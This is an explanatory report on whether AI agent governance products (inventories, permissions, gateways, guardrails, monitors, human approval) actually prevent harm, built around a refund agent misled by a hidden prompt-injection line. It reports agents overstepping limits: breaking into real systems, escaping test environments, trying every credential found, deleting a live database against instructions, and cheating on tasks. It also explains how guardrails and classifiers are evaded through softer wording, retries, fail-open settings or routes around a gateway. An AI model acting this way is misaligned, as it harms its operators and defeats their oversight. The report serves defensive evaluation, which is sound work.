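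According to the Microsoft documentation, administrators can see each agent's data sources and permissions, and can block agents that no longer have an owner. In the example, the inventory would show that the refund agent exists, who is responsible for it, and that it can read emails and pay refunds. It wouldn't affect the $900 refund, but the shop needs this information to set up the other controls. An inventory can also reveal excessive access. Deutscher explains, for instance, that Zenity's product flags agents that can change a database when they only need to read it.

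An inventory fails when it misses an agent, and employees can install agents on their own computers without telling anyone. When Agent 365 went on sale, Microsoft planned to detect such agents on Windows computers, starting with one assistant, OpenClaw. Microsoft reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by November, but nobody knows how many they had left out, so the share of agents that the inventory covers is unknown.

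Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which let an agent act for a signed-in user, from application permissions, which let it act without one and may give it access to data across the whole organisation. A shop's refund agent that answers emails overnight, when no user is signed in, needs application permissions. The shop can let it read the refund mailbox, look up orders and pay refunds, but not export the customer database. If someone then emails to ask for the customer list, the agent can't send it, even if the model outputs a command to do so.

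But the agent needs permission to pay refunds, and that permission alone doesn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $900 one. Permissions also fail when an administrator grants more access than the job requires, perhaps because that is quicker to set up.

### Written rules at the gateway

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks every tool call against written rules. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives the example of a rule that permits refunds under $1,000, so a $500 refund goes through and a $2,000 refund fails. The gateway also refuses any call that no rule permits. The hidden line in the email can't change these outcomes, because the gateway applies the rule outside the agent's code and the rule doesn't depend on the email.

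For the same reason, the rule can't detect that the $900 refund is wrong. A written rule can use only the caller's identity, the tool and the values in the call, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. The refund goes through because $900 is under the limit. In another AWS example, the call includes an order number, an amount and a reason, but the rule can't look up what the customer paid. Adding the price to the call wouldn't help if the agent fills it in, because an agent that follows the hidden line might also give a false price.

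The shop could fix this in the refund tool itself by having it look up the order and reject any refund larger than what the customer paid. This ordinary software check would prevent the $900 refund without any governance product.

Each rule also applies to one call at a time. Ten refunds of $900 would cost the shop $9,000 without breaking the $1,000 limit, unless the refund tool or another system keeps a running total.

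A badly written rule can also cause failures. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule it gives permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. That error would only annoy a customer, but the opposite error could let a forbidden payment through. AWS can also generate rules from plain English, which makes them easier to write, but the shop still has to check them, for example by trying amounts just below, at and above each limit.

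Finally, a gateway protects only the calls that pass through it, as The Hacker News points out. If the refund agent also has its own login for the payment provider, it can pay refunds without the gateway. The shop therefore also has to set permissions so that the agent can reach the payment provider only through the gateway.

### Guardrails and their thresholds

A guardrail is a filter, often an AI model itself, that reads an agent's inputs or proposed actions and blocks some of them. In June 2026 AWS let customers add guardrails to their gateway rules (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). These guardrails check for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data. The guardrail scores each text from 0 to 1, and the gateway blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. The default threshold for prompt attacks is 0.4, according to a Japanese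 consultant's hands-on test, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026).

A guardrail reads the text, so it may catch the hidden line that the written rule can't detect. Suppose a blunt instruction to disregard all rules scores 0.8, while one worded like an ordinary request scores 0.3. At the default threshold, the guardrail would stop only the blunt one. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would stop both, but it might also block a genuine customer who writes "please ignore my last email and refund the whole order".

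Such mistakes add up. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that a detector flags. If the shop receives 2,000 harmless emails a day and the rate is 1%, the guardrail will block 20 emails from genuine customers, and staff will have to deal with them by hand.

A guardrail can also give different results for the same text. Jinno submitted a violent sentence in Japanese to one four times, and it got through once, probably because the score varied around the threshold. Four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a written rule would have produced the same result every time.

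A guardrail also has to receive the right text in a form it can evaluate. In AWS's system, each rule names the field that the guardrail reads. If the rule covers only the request that starts the agent, and the agent later fetches the email through a mail tool, the guardrail won't read the hidden line. The shop would need another check when the agent fetches the email. When Jinno's agent sent its replies piece by piece, the guardrail for outgoing text couldn't evaluate them, and the gateway rejected them all.

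### Logs and a second model

AWS's gateway logs each decision. Zenity's product records the steps in the agent's reasoning that led to a rule violation, along with the user session that started the agent. With a detailed log, the shop could trace the $900 refund to the email, try to recover the money and search for similar cases. But somebody has to notice the refund first, and it broke no written rule. If the log contains tool calls but not the email, the refund will look like any other.

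Some products therefore add a second AI model to review what the agent does. Holistic AI, for example, offers "Sentinel Agents" to monitor AI systems and "Operative Agents" to intervene when a system exceeds set limits. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, argues that automated oversight is necessary because people can't keep up with agents that communicate at high speed.

A second model that receives the email, the order and the proposed refund could flag a $900 refund on a $40 order. A guardrail that checks only the email can't make that comparison. But the hidden line in the email might mislead the second model too, especially if it is the same model as the agent's. The review can stop the refund only if it runs before payment, which delays every customer a little. After payment, it can only raise an alarm or shut the agent down before it pays another refund.

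### Human approval

People can approve an agent before it starts work, or approve its individual actions. In Microsoft's system, an employee needs an administrator's approval to make an agent available to the whole organisation. The administrator can check the agent's data sources, tools and permissions, and later updates need approval too. This review could catch a refund agent with access to the whole customer database, but it happens long before the email arrives.

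The shop could have the gateway refuse large refunds and pass them to staff. PolicyLayer's *AWS just made the case for deterministic policy at the MCP gateway*, a vendor's blog post, describes this arrangement for refunds above $1,000. With that threshold, staff would not see the $900 refund. If staff had to approve every refund, 300 a day at two minutes each would take ten hours, and they may stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of legitimate ones. Asking them to approve only refunds that exceed the price of the order would take little time and would catch the $900 refund.

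The result also depends on what the approver sees. An agent's summary such as "defective product, refund $900" gives the approver little reason to refuse. If the screen also shows the original order for $40, the error is obvious. Compulsory approval prevents the agent from paying by itself, but the payment then depends on a person's judgement.

### Compliance software

Compliance software stores a company's AI policies, risk assessments and evidence, and compares them with what laws and standards require. Truyo (2026), a vendor, says its product lists uses of AI, assesses their risks and manages privacy requirements. In October 2026 the data company Collibra bought the Munich firm trail ML to automate compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026).

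The software might store a risk assessment for the refund agent, the name of the manager who approved the agent, and a policy that limits refunds to $1,000. These records can lead the shop to consider prompt injection before it starts using the agent, and they give an auditor something to check, but they don't stop the $900 refund.

The main danger is that the documents don't match the systems. The policy may set a limit of $1,000 that nobody has entered in the gateway. The firm would then resemble the hospitals that Angst and colleagues describe as buying security technology without building it into daily work. Gartner advises buyers to choose platforms that also enforce policies while the AI is running. Such a platform contains or controls a gateway or guardrail, which the buyer can examine separately.

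### When a preventive control only records

Changing a setting can turn a part that prevents harmful actions into one that only records them. According to the AWS documentation, AWS's gateway has a log-only mode in which it checks whether the rules allow a call but doesn't enforce the result. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test of this mode with the refund tool, in which the $2,000 refund that the gateway would normally have blocked went through.

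Jinno recommends starting in log-only mode so that a firm can see how a guardrail scores real requests before the guardrail blocks any customers. But if nobody switches the mode afterwards, the gateway won't block anything, and the same is true of EDR that only raises alerts.

A firm also has to decide what happens when a check stops working. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a "fail-open" setting for its gateway, which lets requests continue unchecked while the guardrail service is unavailable. If the setting is off, the gateway rejects those requests, and the shop's customers have to wait for their refunds. An hour's delay is probably better for the shop than an hour of unchecked payments, but a hospital might decide differently for an agent that passes on urgent messages.

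## What is known about whether agent governance products work

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public study comparing incidents at firms that do and don't use an agent governance product. The public record of incidents also lacks the data for such a study. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events involving AI agents. For 390 of them, the sources don't show how any control performed, and organisations seldom report cases in which a control worked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the catalogue can't show how often agents fail or whether controls work. Their employer sells agent security products, so they had no commercial reason to play down the evidence.

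Buyers therefore have to rely on surveys, tests and accounts of individual incidents.

### What Gartner and IBM counted

Gartner surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025 and reported that those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness in AI governance" as those without one. This outcome isn't a count of incidents, and Gartner's announcement doesn't define it. Such platforms produce inventories and compliance reports, so a firm that buys one may rate its governance as effective simply because it now has these records.

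Gartner also leaves out the two percentages behind the ratio, which could be 68% and 20% or 6.8% and 2%. Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) appears to use the same survey, which covered organisations with at least 250 employees. Its outcome measure is business value, so it doesn't provide the missing percentages either.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) is the source of the claim that 97% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper AI access controls. The study covered 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. About 78 of them (13%) had a breach involving an AI model or application, and about 76 of those lacked proper controls. IBM doesn't say how many of the other 522 lacked them, so the 97% figure doesn't establish its claim that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached" (IBM,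 2025). If 97% of the others also lacked controls, the data would show no link between controls and AI-related breaches.

A year later, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) provided part of the missing denominator. It reported that about a fifth of 602 breached organisations had an AI-related breach, and that 92% of those lacked proper access controls. Only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions about access controls measured the same thing, the figures imply this table.

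| | AI-related breach | Other breach only | All | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| Without access controls | 110 | 251 | 361 | 30% |

The relative risk is about 0.14, but this may overstate the benefit of controls, because a firm that has just had a breach is likely to call its controls improper, whatever it thought of them before. If 30 of the 110 firms in the second row had controls and judged them improper only after the breach, the relative risk rises to 0.75. A firm can also set up access controls without a governance product.

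IBM's 2025 report associates "AI governance technology" with breaches that cost about $192,000 less. It also associates tools against attacks by quantum computers with a saving of $197,000, although such attacks almost certainly did not cause the breaches in the sample. Firms that buy advanced security tools probably handle breaches better in general. IBM also examined each factor in isolation, and the savings from all 21 helpful factors add up to $3.8 million, compared with an average breach cost of $4.44 million.

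### How often classifiers and people miss dangerous actions

Error rates are better documented than incidents, especially for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code used to ask the user for approval before running most commands. In its newer auto mode, a guardrail that Anthropic calls a classifier decides whether to allow them. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

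Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks any agent action riskier than reading files or editing the user's project. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks the actions the first stage flagged, which lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

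The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

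The next table adds later results from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Test | Who or what checked | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Auto mode | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the firm | Auto mode | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety firm | Auto mode, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |
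| A dangerous command shown to 1,053 paid testers | Auto mode | 11% |
| The same command | The testers | 86% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary on a developer site, reports that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions in an independent test with requests of varying clarity. Attacks adapted to a particular guardrail also get past it more often than fixed test attacks do.

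People did far worse than the classifier in Anthropic's experiment. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer who is.

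Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off.

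### Does the guardrail deserve the credit?

A low rate of successful attacks can mean that the guardrail works or that the model rarely does anything harmful. Bouke (2026) makes this distinction in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, an audit of 102 agent safety evaluations. Only 11 of them scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Claude models resist prompt injection in auto mode. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But with all approvals switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still just 0.09%, or about two successes if the testers used the same three models. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that auto mode prevents prompt injection, because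 the models resisted nearly every attack without it. The effect of OpenAI's automatic review was easier to measure because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, 19% of the time with full access. With automatic review, 5.8% succeeded, a relative risk of 0.31.

Rare failures also make it hard to compare written rules with enforced ones. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and found boundary crossings in only 4 of the 60 runs that had neutral instructions and no enforced gate. At that rate, a study would need about 670 runs in each group to detect a halving, and the researchers' preset analysis was inconclusive. The gate did stop some attempts, including seven by one agent to use a forbidden command that would have deleted calendar data. That agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

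Longer instructions aren't a reliable substitute for a gate. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports that adding a comprehensive governance procedure to an agent's instructions helped only models with spare reasoning capacity.

Laboratory tests can also favour the product. In *AIR* (2026), a system wrote new guardrail rules after each incident, and incidents among 100 simulated coding tasks fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. But each round used the same tasks, so the later rounds tested the rules on the incidents that had prompted them, and a firm's next incident may be quite different. Tests of prompt injection also miss incidents that involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue includes 92 such events, 87 of which caused real harm.

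The closest to outcome evidence is Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a relative risk of 0.38 for auto mode.

The number of sessions that the safety systems didn't flag is missing. Suppose the systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic could have avoided the self-selection by switching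 accounts to the new default in random order, then comparing harm across all sessions.

### Eight catches among 4,000 false alarms

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A guardrail with Anthropic's published error rates catches 83% of the harmful actions, or about eight. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 4,000, so only about one in 480 of the actions it blocks is harmful.

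| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |

The guardrail is equally accurate in every row. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, more than 99% of its alarms would be real, so a vendor can truthfully report a figure from which a buyer can learn little about daily use.

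How much work the false alarms create depends on who deals with them. If staff spent one minute on each, 4,000 alarms a day would take 67 hours. Staff might also start to dismiss them automatically, as the testers did with approval requests. Anthropic avoids most of this work by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms then mostly use computing time, which may well be worth it to catch eight harmful actions a day.

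But retries also give the agent more chances to get a harmful action through. If the classifier misses 17% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it. Attempts at the same goal probably resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower.

### What could have stopped the 2026 incidents?

Bouke also audited 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents exceeded their limits. Most happened while AI developers or outside testers were evaluating models, and only one occurred in a deployed product. The next table lists some of these incidents with the conditions Bouke identified. The last column is an inference from those conditions.

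| Incident | Conditions that allowed it | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (May 2026) | Open internet access, exposed credentials, loose permissions | Network block, tighter permissions |
| An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal (June 2026) | Open internet access, exposed credentials, loose permissions | Network block, tighter permissions |
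| Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark reached real systems (April to July 2026) | Open internet access, a test target that matched a real one | Network block, gateway with a list of permitted targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a software package (2026) | Open internet access, misconfiguration | Network block, gateway rule against publishing |
| Agents in a UK AI Security Institute test acted against real people and organisations (July 2026) | Open internet access, exposed credentials | Network block, human approval of outside contact |
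| The AI model Kimi K3 left its benchmark environment (2026) | Open internet access, misconfiguration | Network block |
| A coding agent deleted a live database at Replit, a software company (July 2025) | Permission to change the database | Read-only access, human approval |

Environments that should have been isolated had open internet access in 19 of the 22 incidents. An ordinary firewall can block that access, so the most widely useful control in these incidents isn't one of the seven parts of a governance product. A gateway could have blocked it only if the agents had had no other route to the internet.

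A guardrail would have faced a harder problem in the hacking tests, because the agents' task was to break into systems and the commands for attacking a real company look much the same as those for attacking a simulated one. Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it identified the target as real, but it had already got in. Monitoring can also be slow. OpenAI's agent reached the Australian portal on 18 June, and OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August.

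Some causes lay in the task itself. OpenAI's evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In a separate incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times. Giving agents a working way to stop may therefore prevent some incidents. In another test that Bouke cites, letting GPT-5 refer a task to a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

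After an agent fails, it is easy to name a control that could have prevented the failure, and the counting method can favour basic controls. *The CASE Framework* (2026) assigns each failure to the first layer of control that could have interrupted it, and acknowledges that this rule inflates the share of failures assigned to the most basic layer. Of those failures, 68% also involved a failure of supervision.

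Three of the incidents may also reflect one faulty setup, because the tests of Opus 4.7, Gemini and Muse Spark all involved the same evaluator, Irregular. Developers had meant to isolate many of these environments but configured the isolation wrongly, and a customer can misconfigure a governance product too.

The deleted database is closer to what an ordinary customer might experience. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agent reportedly ignored repeated instructions not to make changes. A check that runs after the agent reports back would have come too late. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) explains that preventing a destructive action requires a permission, an isolated environment or human approval beforehand.

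### Governance tools that let attackers in

Attackers can use governance tools to get into a firm, as they have with VPN devices. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which firms can call many AI models and manage their access keys. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of its software package. The package index removed them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The code searched computers for passwords and cloud access keys and sent them to the attackers. The LiteLLM team believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software.

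The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of affected firms. Fortune (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed company and user data.

LiteLLM's official gateway image was safe because it specified the exact version of each component and so didn't download the malicious ones. Some firms may have been exposed without knowing they used LiteLLM, because other AI software installed it automatically. An inventory that lists agents but not their software components would not have included LiteLLM.

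Attackers have also exploited flaws in the gateway. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added one to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May 2026 and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Help Net Security reports in *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* that CISA later confirmed attacks on another.

On 11 May attackers published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, a software library for building guardrails. Researchers spotted it within about two hours, and the maintainers found no evidence that anyone had stolen user data through their systems (OSV, *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6*, 2026). The malicious code could spread to other packages and steal credentials from the computers that installed it (OSV, *MAL-2026-3607*, 2026).

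These cases don't show that gateways and guardrails do more harm than good, since nobody has counted the incidents they prevent. But a gateway that holds the keys to every AI service a firm uses is a valuable target, so a firm that adds one should count it as part of its attack surface.

### Does the evidence on older controls carry over?

Without outcome evidence on agent governance products, a buyer might rely on evidence of how well permissions, hardening and monitoring work in ordinary security, mainly because agents use the same accounts, networks and databases as people do. Many causes of AI-related breaches are also familiar. IBM traced such breaches in 2026 to compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services.

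But the older evidence is uncertain. Marsh's result for managing administrator rights, for example, may partly reflect how well firms are run, so it can't be applied to agents. Agents also start with legitimate access, unlike outside attackers, and they can make many attempts quickly.

Permissions have the strongest claim to carry over. Bouke expresses the chance that an agent causes a forbidden effect at a given attempt as

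e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. A permission lowers b whatever the agent's reason for trying. In one test that Bouke cites, an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended without a prohibited effect. In another, it attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in only 3.

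Permissions enforced outside the model also still apply when the agent loses track of its instructions. In another test, agents broke their limits in 87% of runs when a summary of the earlier conversation left those limits out. Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its work, though, such as a refund agent's power to pay refunds. The evidence therefore supports removing unnecessary access, but it doesn't show that an agent is safe with the access that remains.

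Hardening should carry over fairly well where it closes a route that an agent or attacker could use. Blocking internet access would have prevented most of the test incidents, and pinning component versions protected users of LiteLLM's official image. Removing old credentials from backup files would have left the agent in the gate test with fewer credentials to try. But no secure setting makes a model immune to a misleading email. Many business agents also need internet access, so their owners can't isolate them as completely as a test environment.

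The case is weakest for monitoring. A human team like At-Bay's needs minutes to shut out an intruder, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. Automatic blocking is fast enough, but EDR looks for malicious software and behaviour, so it may miss a harmful agent that uses an approved tool in the ordinary way. To prevent harm, a monitoring product has to recognise the few bad actions before they take effect, which still seems difficult, judging by published error rates.

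## How a buyer can test a vendor's assertions

There is no public evidence on whether agent governance products reduce incidents, so a buyer has to judge whatever evidence the vendor offers and, if possible, measure the product's effect on the buyer's own agents.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The table ranks the evidence a vendor may offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
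|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | The product runs at a firm like the buyer's | The vendor picks satisfied customers |
| Customer survey | Staff find the product useful | Opinions, not counts of incidents |
| Vendor's own test | The product catches the cases in the test | The vendor picks the cases and settings |
| Independent test | The product catches cases that someone else picked | Daily use may differ from the test |
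| Comparison with non-customers | Customers have better results | Firms that buy differ from firms that don't |
| Randomised rollout | The product caused the better results | The results measured may not include losses |

The order can change with the quality of the work. A careful independent test is better evidence than a comparison of firms that doesn't account for their size.

Microsoft has published studies of the two strongest kinds. They cover AI tools that help security staff, not products that control agents, but few vendors test their products this thoroughly. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compares 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant with 88 similar ones that had not. In the third month, adoption was associated with a 30% shorter time to resolve a security incident. The 95% confidence interval,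 calculated from the published figures, runs from almost no reduction to about 51%. The study matched the groups on industry, country and software licences, but some adopters may also have received a bigger budget and hired more analysts, which could explain part of the difference. The firms with the most to gain are also the most likely to buy, so other firms can expect a smaller reduction.

A randomised trial avoids both problems. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 security analysts to sort reported emails with or without an AI agent. Those with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure applies only if the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the study's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. At 80% accuracy, which is close to what Microsoft measured on larger samples, analysts with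 the agent would find 5.0 times as many per minute. They would also find 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone, a difference that chance could explain. The trial is therefore much better evidence that the agent makes analysts faster than that it improves protection.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) also measured accuracy and time. None of these studies counted breaches, so a vendor with good randomised evidence may still have no evidence on whether its product reduces losses.

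### Taking a sales pitch apart

Suppose a vendor advertises "70% fewer agent incidents, and no breach among our 200 customers". The buyer should ask who counted the incidents, what the vendor compared them with, and how long the customers had used the product.

If the product counted the incidents, an "incident" may just be an alert, and the vendor could cut alerts by 70% by raising a threshold. The vendor's "200 customers" may also exclude former customers, including any that cancelled their contracts after a breach.

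The 70% probably comes from comparing customers before and after they bought the product. Suppose they normally have four incidents a quarter but tend to buy after a bad quarter with ten. Incidents would then fall back to four without any product. If they fall to three, the vendor can truthfully advertise a 70% drop, although the product prevented only one of the four expected incidents. Customers may also have switched to a better AI model or given their agents less work. A fair comparison would use incidents per 1,000 tasks, both for customers and for similar firms without the product over the same months.

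Even a full year without a breach among the 200 customers would be consistent, by the rule of three, with the ordinary rate of insurance claims, about 1.5% a year. If they have used the product for only four months on average, the record covers just 67 customer-years, and their true rate could be as high as 4.5%. The vendor may also count only breaches that an agent caused. If those occur at a tenth of the ordinary rate, 200 firms without the product would have a 74% chance of having none in a year.

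A more informative pitch would be: "For six months, we switched blocking on for 35 customers chosen at random and left it off for 35 others. Reviewers who didn't know which customers had blocking found 6 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks with it and 20 without." That is also a 70% reduction, but the buyer can see how the vendor arrived at it.

### What to measure when breaches are too rare

A firm can't test a product by waiting for enough breaches, because serious events would be too rare even for a very large user of agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding-agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them in deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions.

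Smaller failures are more common, and a firm whose agents perform thousands of tasks can count them.

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Tasks in which the agent changed the wrong thing, or did more than the task required, per 1,000 tasks |
| Blocked legitimate work | Legitimate tasks that the product stopped or delayed, per 1,000 tasks |
| Response time | Time from an unauthorised action until someone stops or reverses it |
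| Staff time | Hours spent on alerts, approvals and upkeep |

The definition of an unauthorised action follows *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which scores separately whether an agent acted on the wrong target and whether it exceeded the task's scope. Counting only completed tasks would hide both failures, because an agent can finish a job and also delete something unrelated. The study also records tasks left undone. Without that measure, a product that blocked everything would get a perfect score. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) similarly recommends measuring technical results, people's work and management controls separately, since a strict control can improve governance and still fail if it blocks too many legitimate tasks.

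The firm should choose one main outcome before the trial starts. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, a useless product has a 40% chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one.

### Running the trial

For about the first month of the trial, the product can record what every team's agents do without blocking anything. The firm can then measure its normal rate of unauthorised actions and see how much legitimate work the product would have stopped.

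The firm then switches blocking on for half the teams, chosen by lottery. The other half keep their existing permissions and checks, so that the firm can measure what the product adds to current practice. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) recommends assigning whole teams or departments in workplace experiments, since colleagues talk to each other. People who share an office may also share agents, instructions and ways around a block. If the recordings reveal serious harm in a team without blocking, staff should step in, but the action still counts in the results.

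Both groups need the same recording system, preferably one that is independent of the product. Otherwise the product may find more incidents only because it records more activity, or it may miss actions that bypass it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two recording channels because coding agents can read and edit files without going through the command line. Reviewers should judge the records without knowing which group a team belongs to. An AI model can do a first pass if it is used the same way for both groups and people check a sample of its decisions.

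At the end, the firm should compare the teams by the group the lottery assigned them to, including any that switched the product off. Teams may switch it off because it blocks too much, and leaving them out would hide that problem. Le also recommends reporting how many teams dropped out and the size of the effect, with a confidence interval.

### How many teams the trial needs

Suppose agents take an unauthorised action in 2% of tasks and the firm wants to detect a halving to 1%. The sample-size formula from the first section gives about 2,310 tasks per group. But that formula treats tasks as independent, and tasks within one team tend to have similar results because the team uses the same agents and habits. The firm therefore has to multiply the number of tasks by the design effect:

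design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of tasks per team. ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar results are within a team. It is 0 if results from the same team are no more alike than results from different teams, and 1 if every task in a team has the same result.

With 200 tasks per team and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. The trial then needs about 6,900 tasks per group, or 35 teams with blocking and 35 without. Raising the number of tasks per team to 1,000 would only reduce this to 26 teams per group, and even with unlimited tasks the trial would need 24. For this reason, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that the number of groups (here, teams) usually matters more than their size.

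The ICC is hard to know beforehand, as *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* points out, and the number of teams needed depends heavily on it. If the ICC were 0.05, the same trial would need 127 teams per group. The month of recording can provide a rough estimate of the ICC.

The firm should also size its trial to detect the smallest reduction that would justify the price, not the 70% the vendor claims. Detecting a 70% reduction would take only about 1,020 tasks per group before the adjustment for teams, less than half the number needed to detect a 50% reduction. If the product actually halves unauthorised actions, a trial that small could easily miss the effect.

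Few firms have 70 teams that use agents. A smaller firm can turn blocking on for one team at a time, in random order, so that each team provides data from before and after the change. The analysis then has to allow for other changes over time, such as a new AI model introduced halfway through.

### Planting test cases

Planted cases also reduce the number of teams a trial needs, because they make unauthorised actions more common. The firm gives its agents tasks that are likely to lead them to overstep, with fake passwords and disposable copies of databases. If agents overstep in 20% of these cases and the product halves that rate, a trial with 20 cases per team and an ICC of 0.01 needs 12 teams per group instead of 35.

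The wording of the test cases can determine the result. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. Staff rarely list what an agent must leave alone, so buyers should leave such lists out of the requests they plant.

Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) therefore cut real programming sessions partway through and let an AI model continue them in the user's style. Another AI model was then shown pairs of sessions and asked to pick the more realistic one. It chose the continuations over unrelated real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that a model had invented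 from scratch. A firm could build test cases from its own past sessions in the same way.

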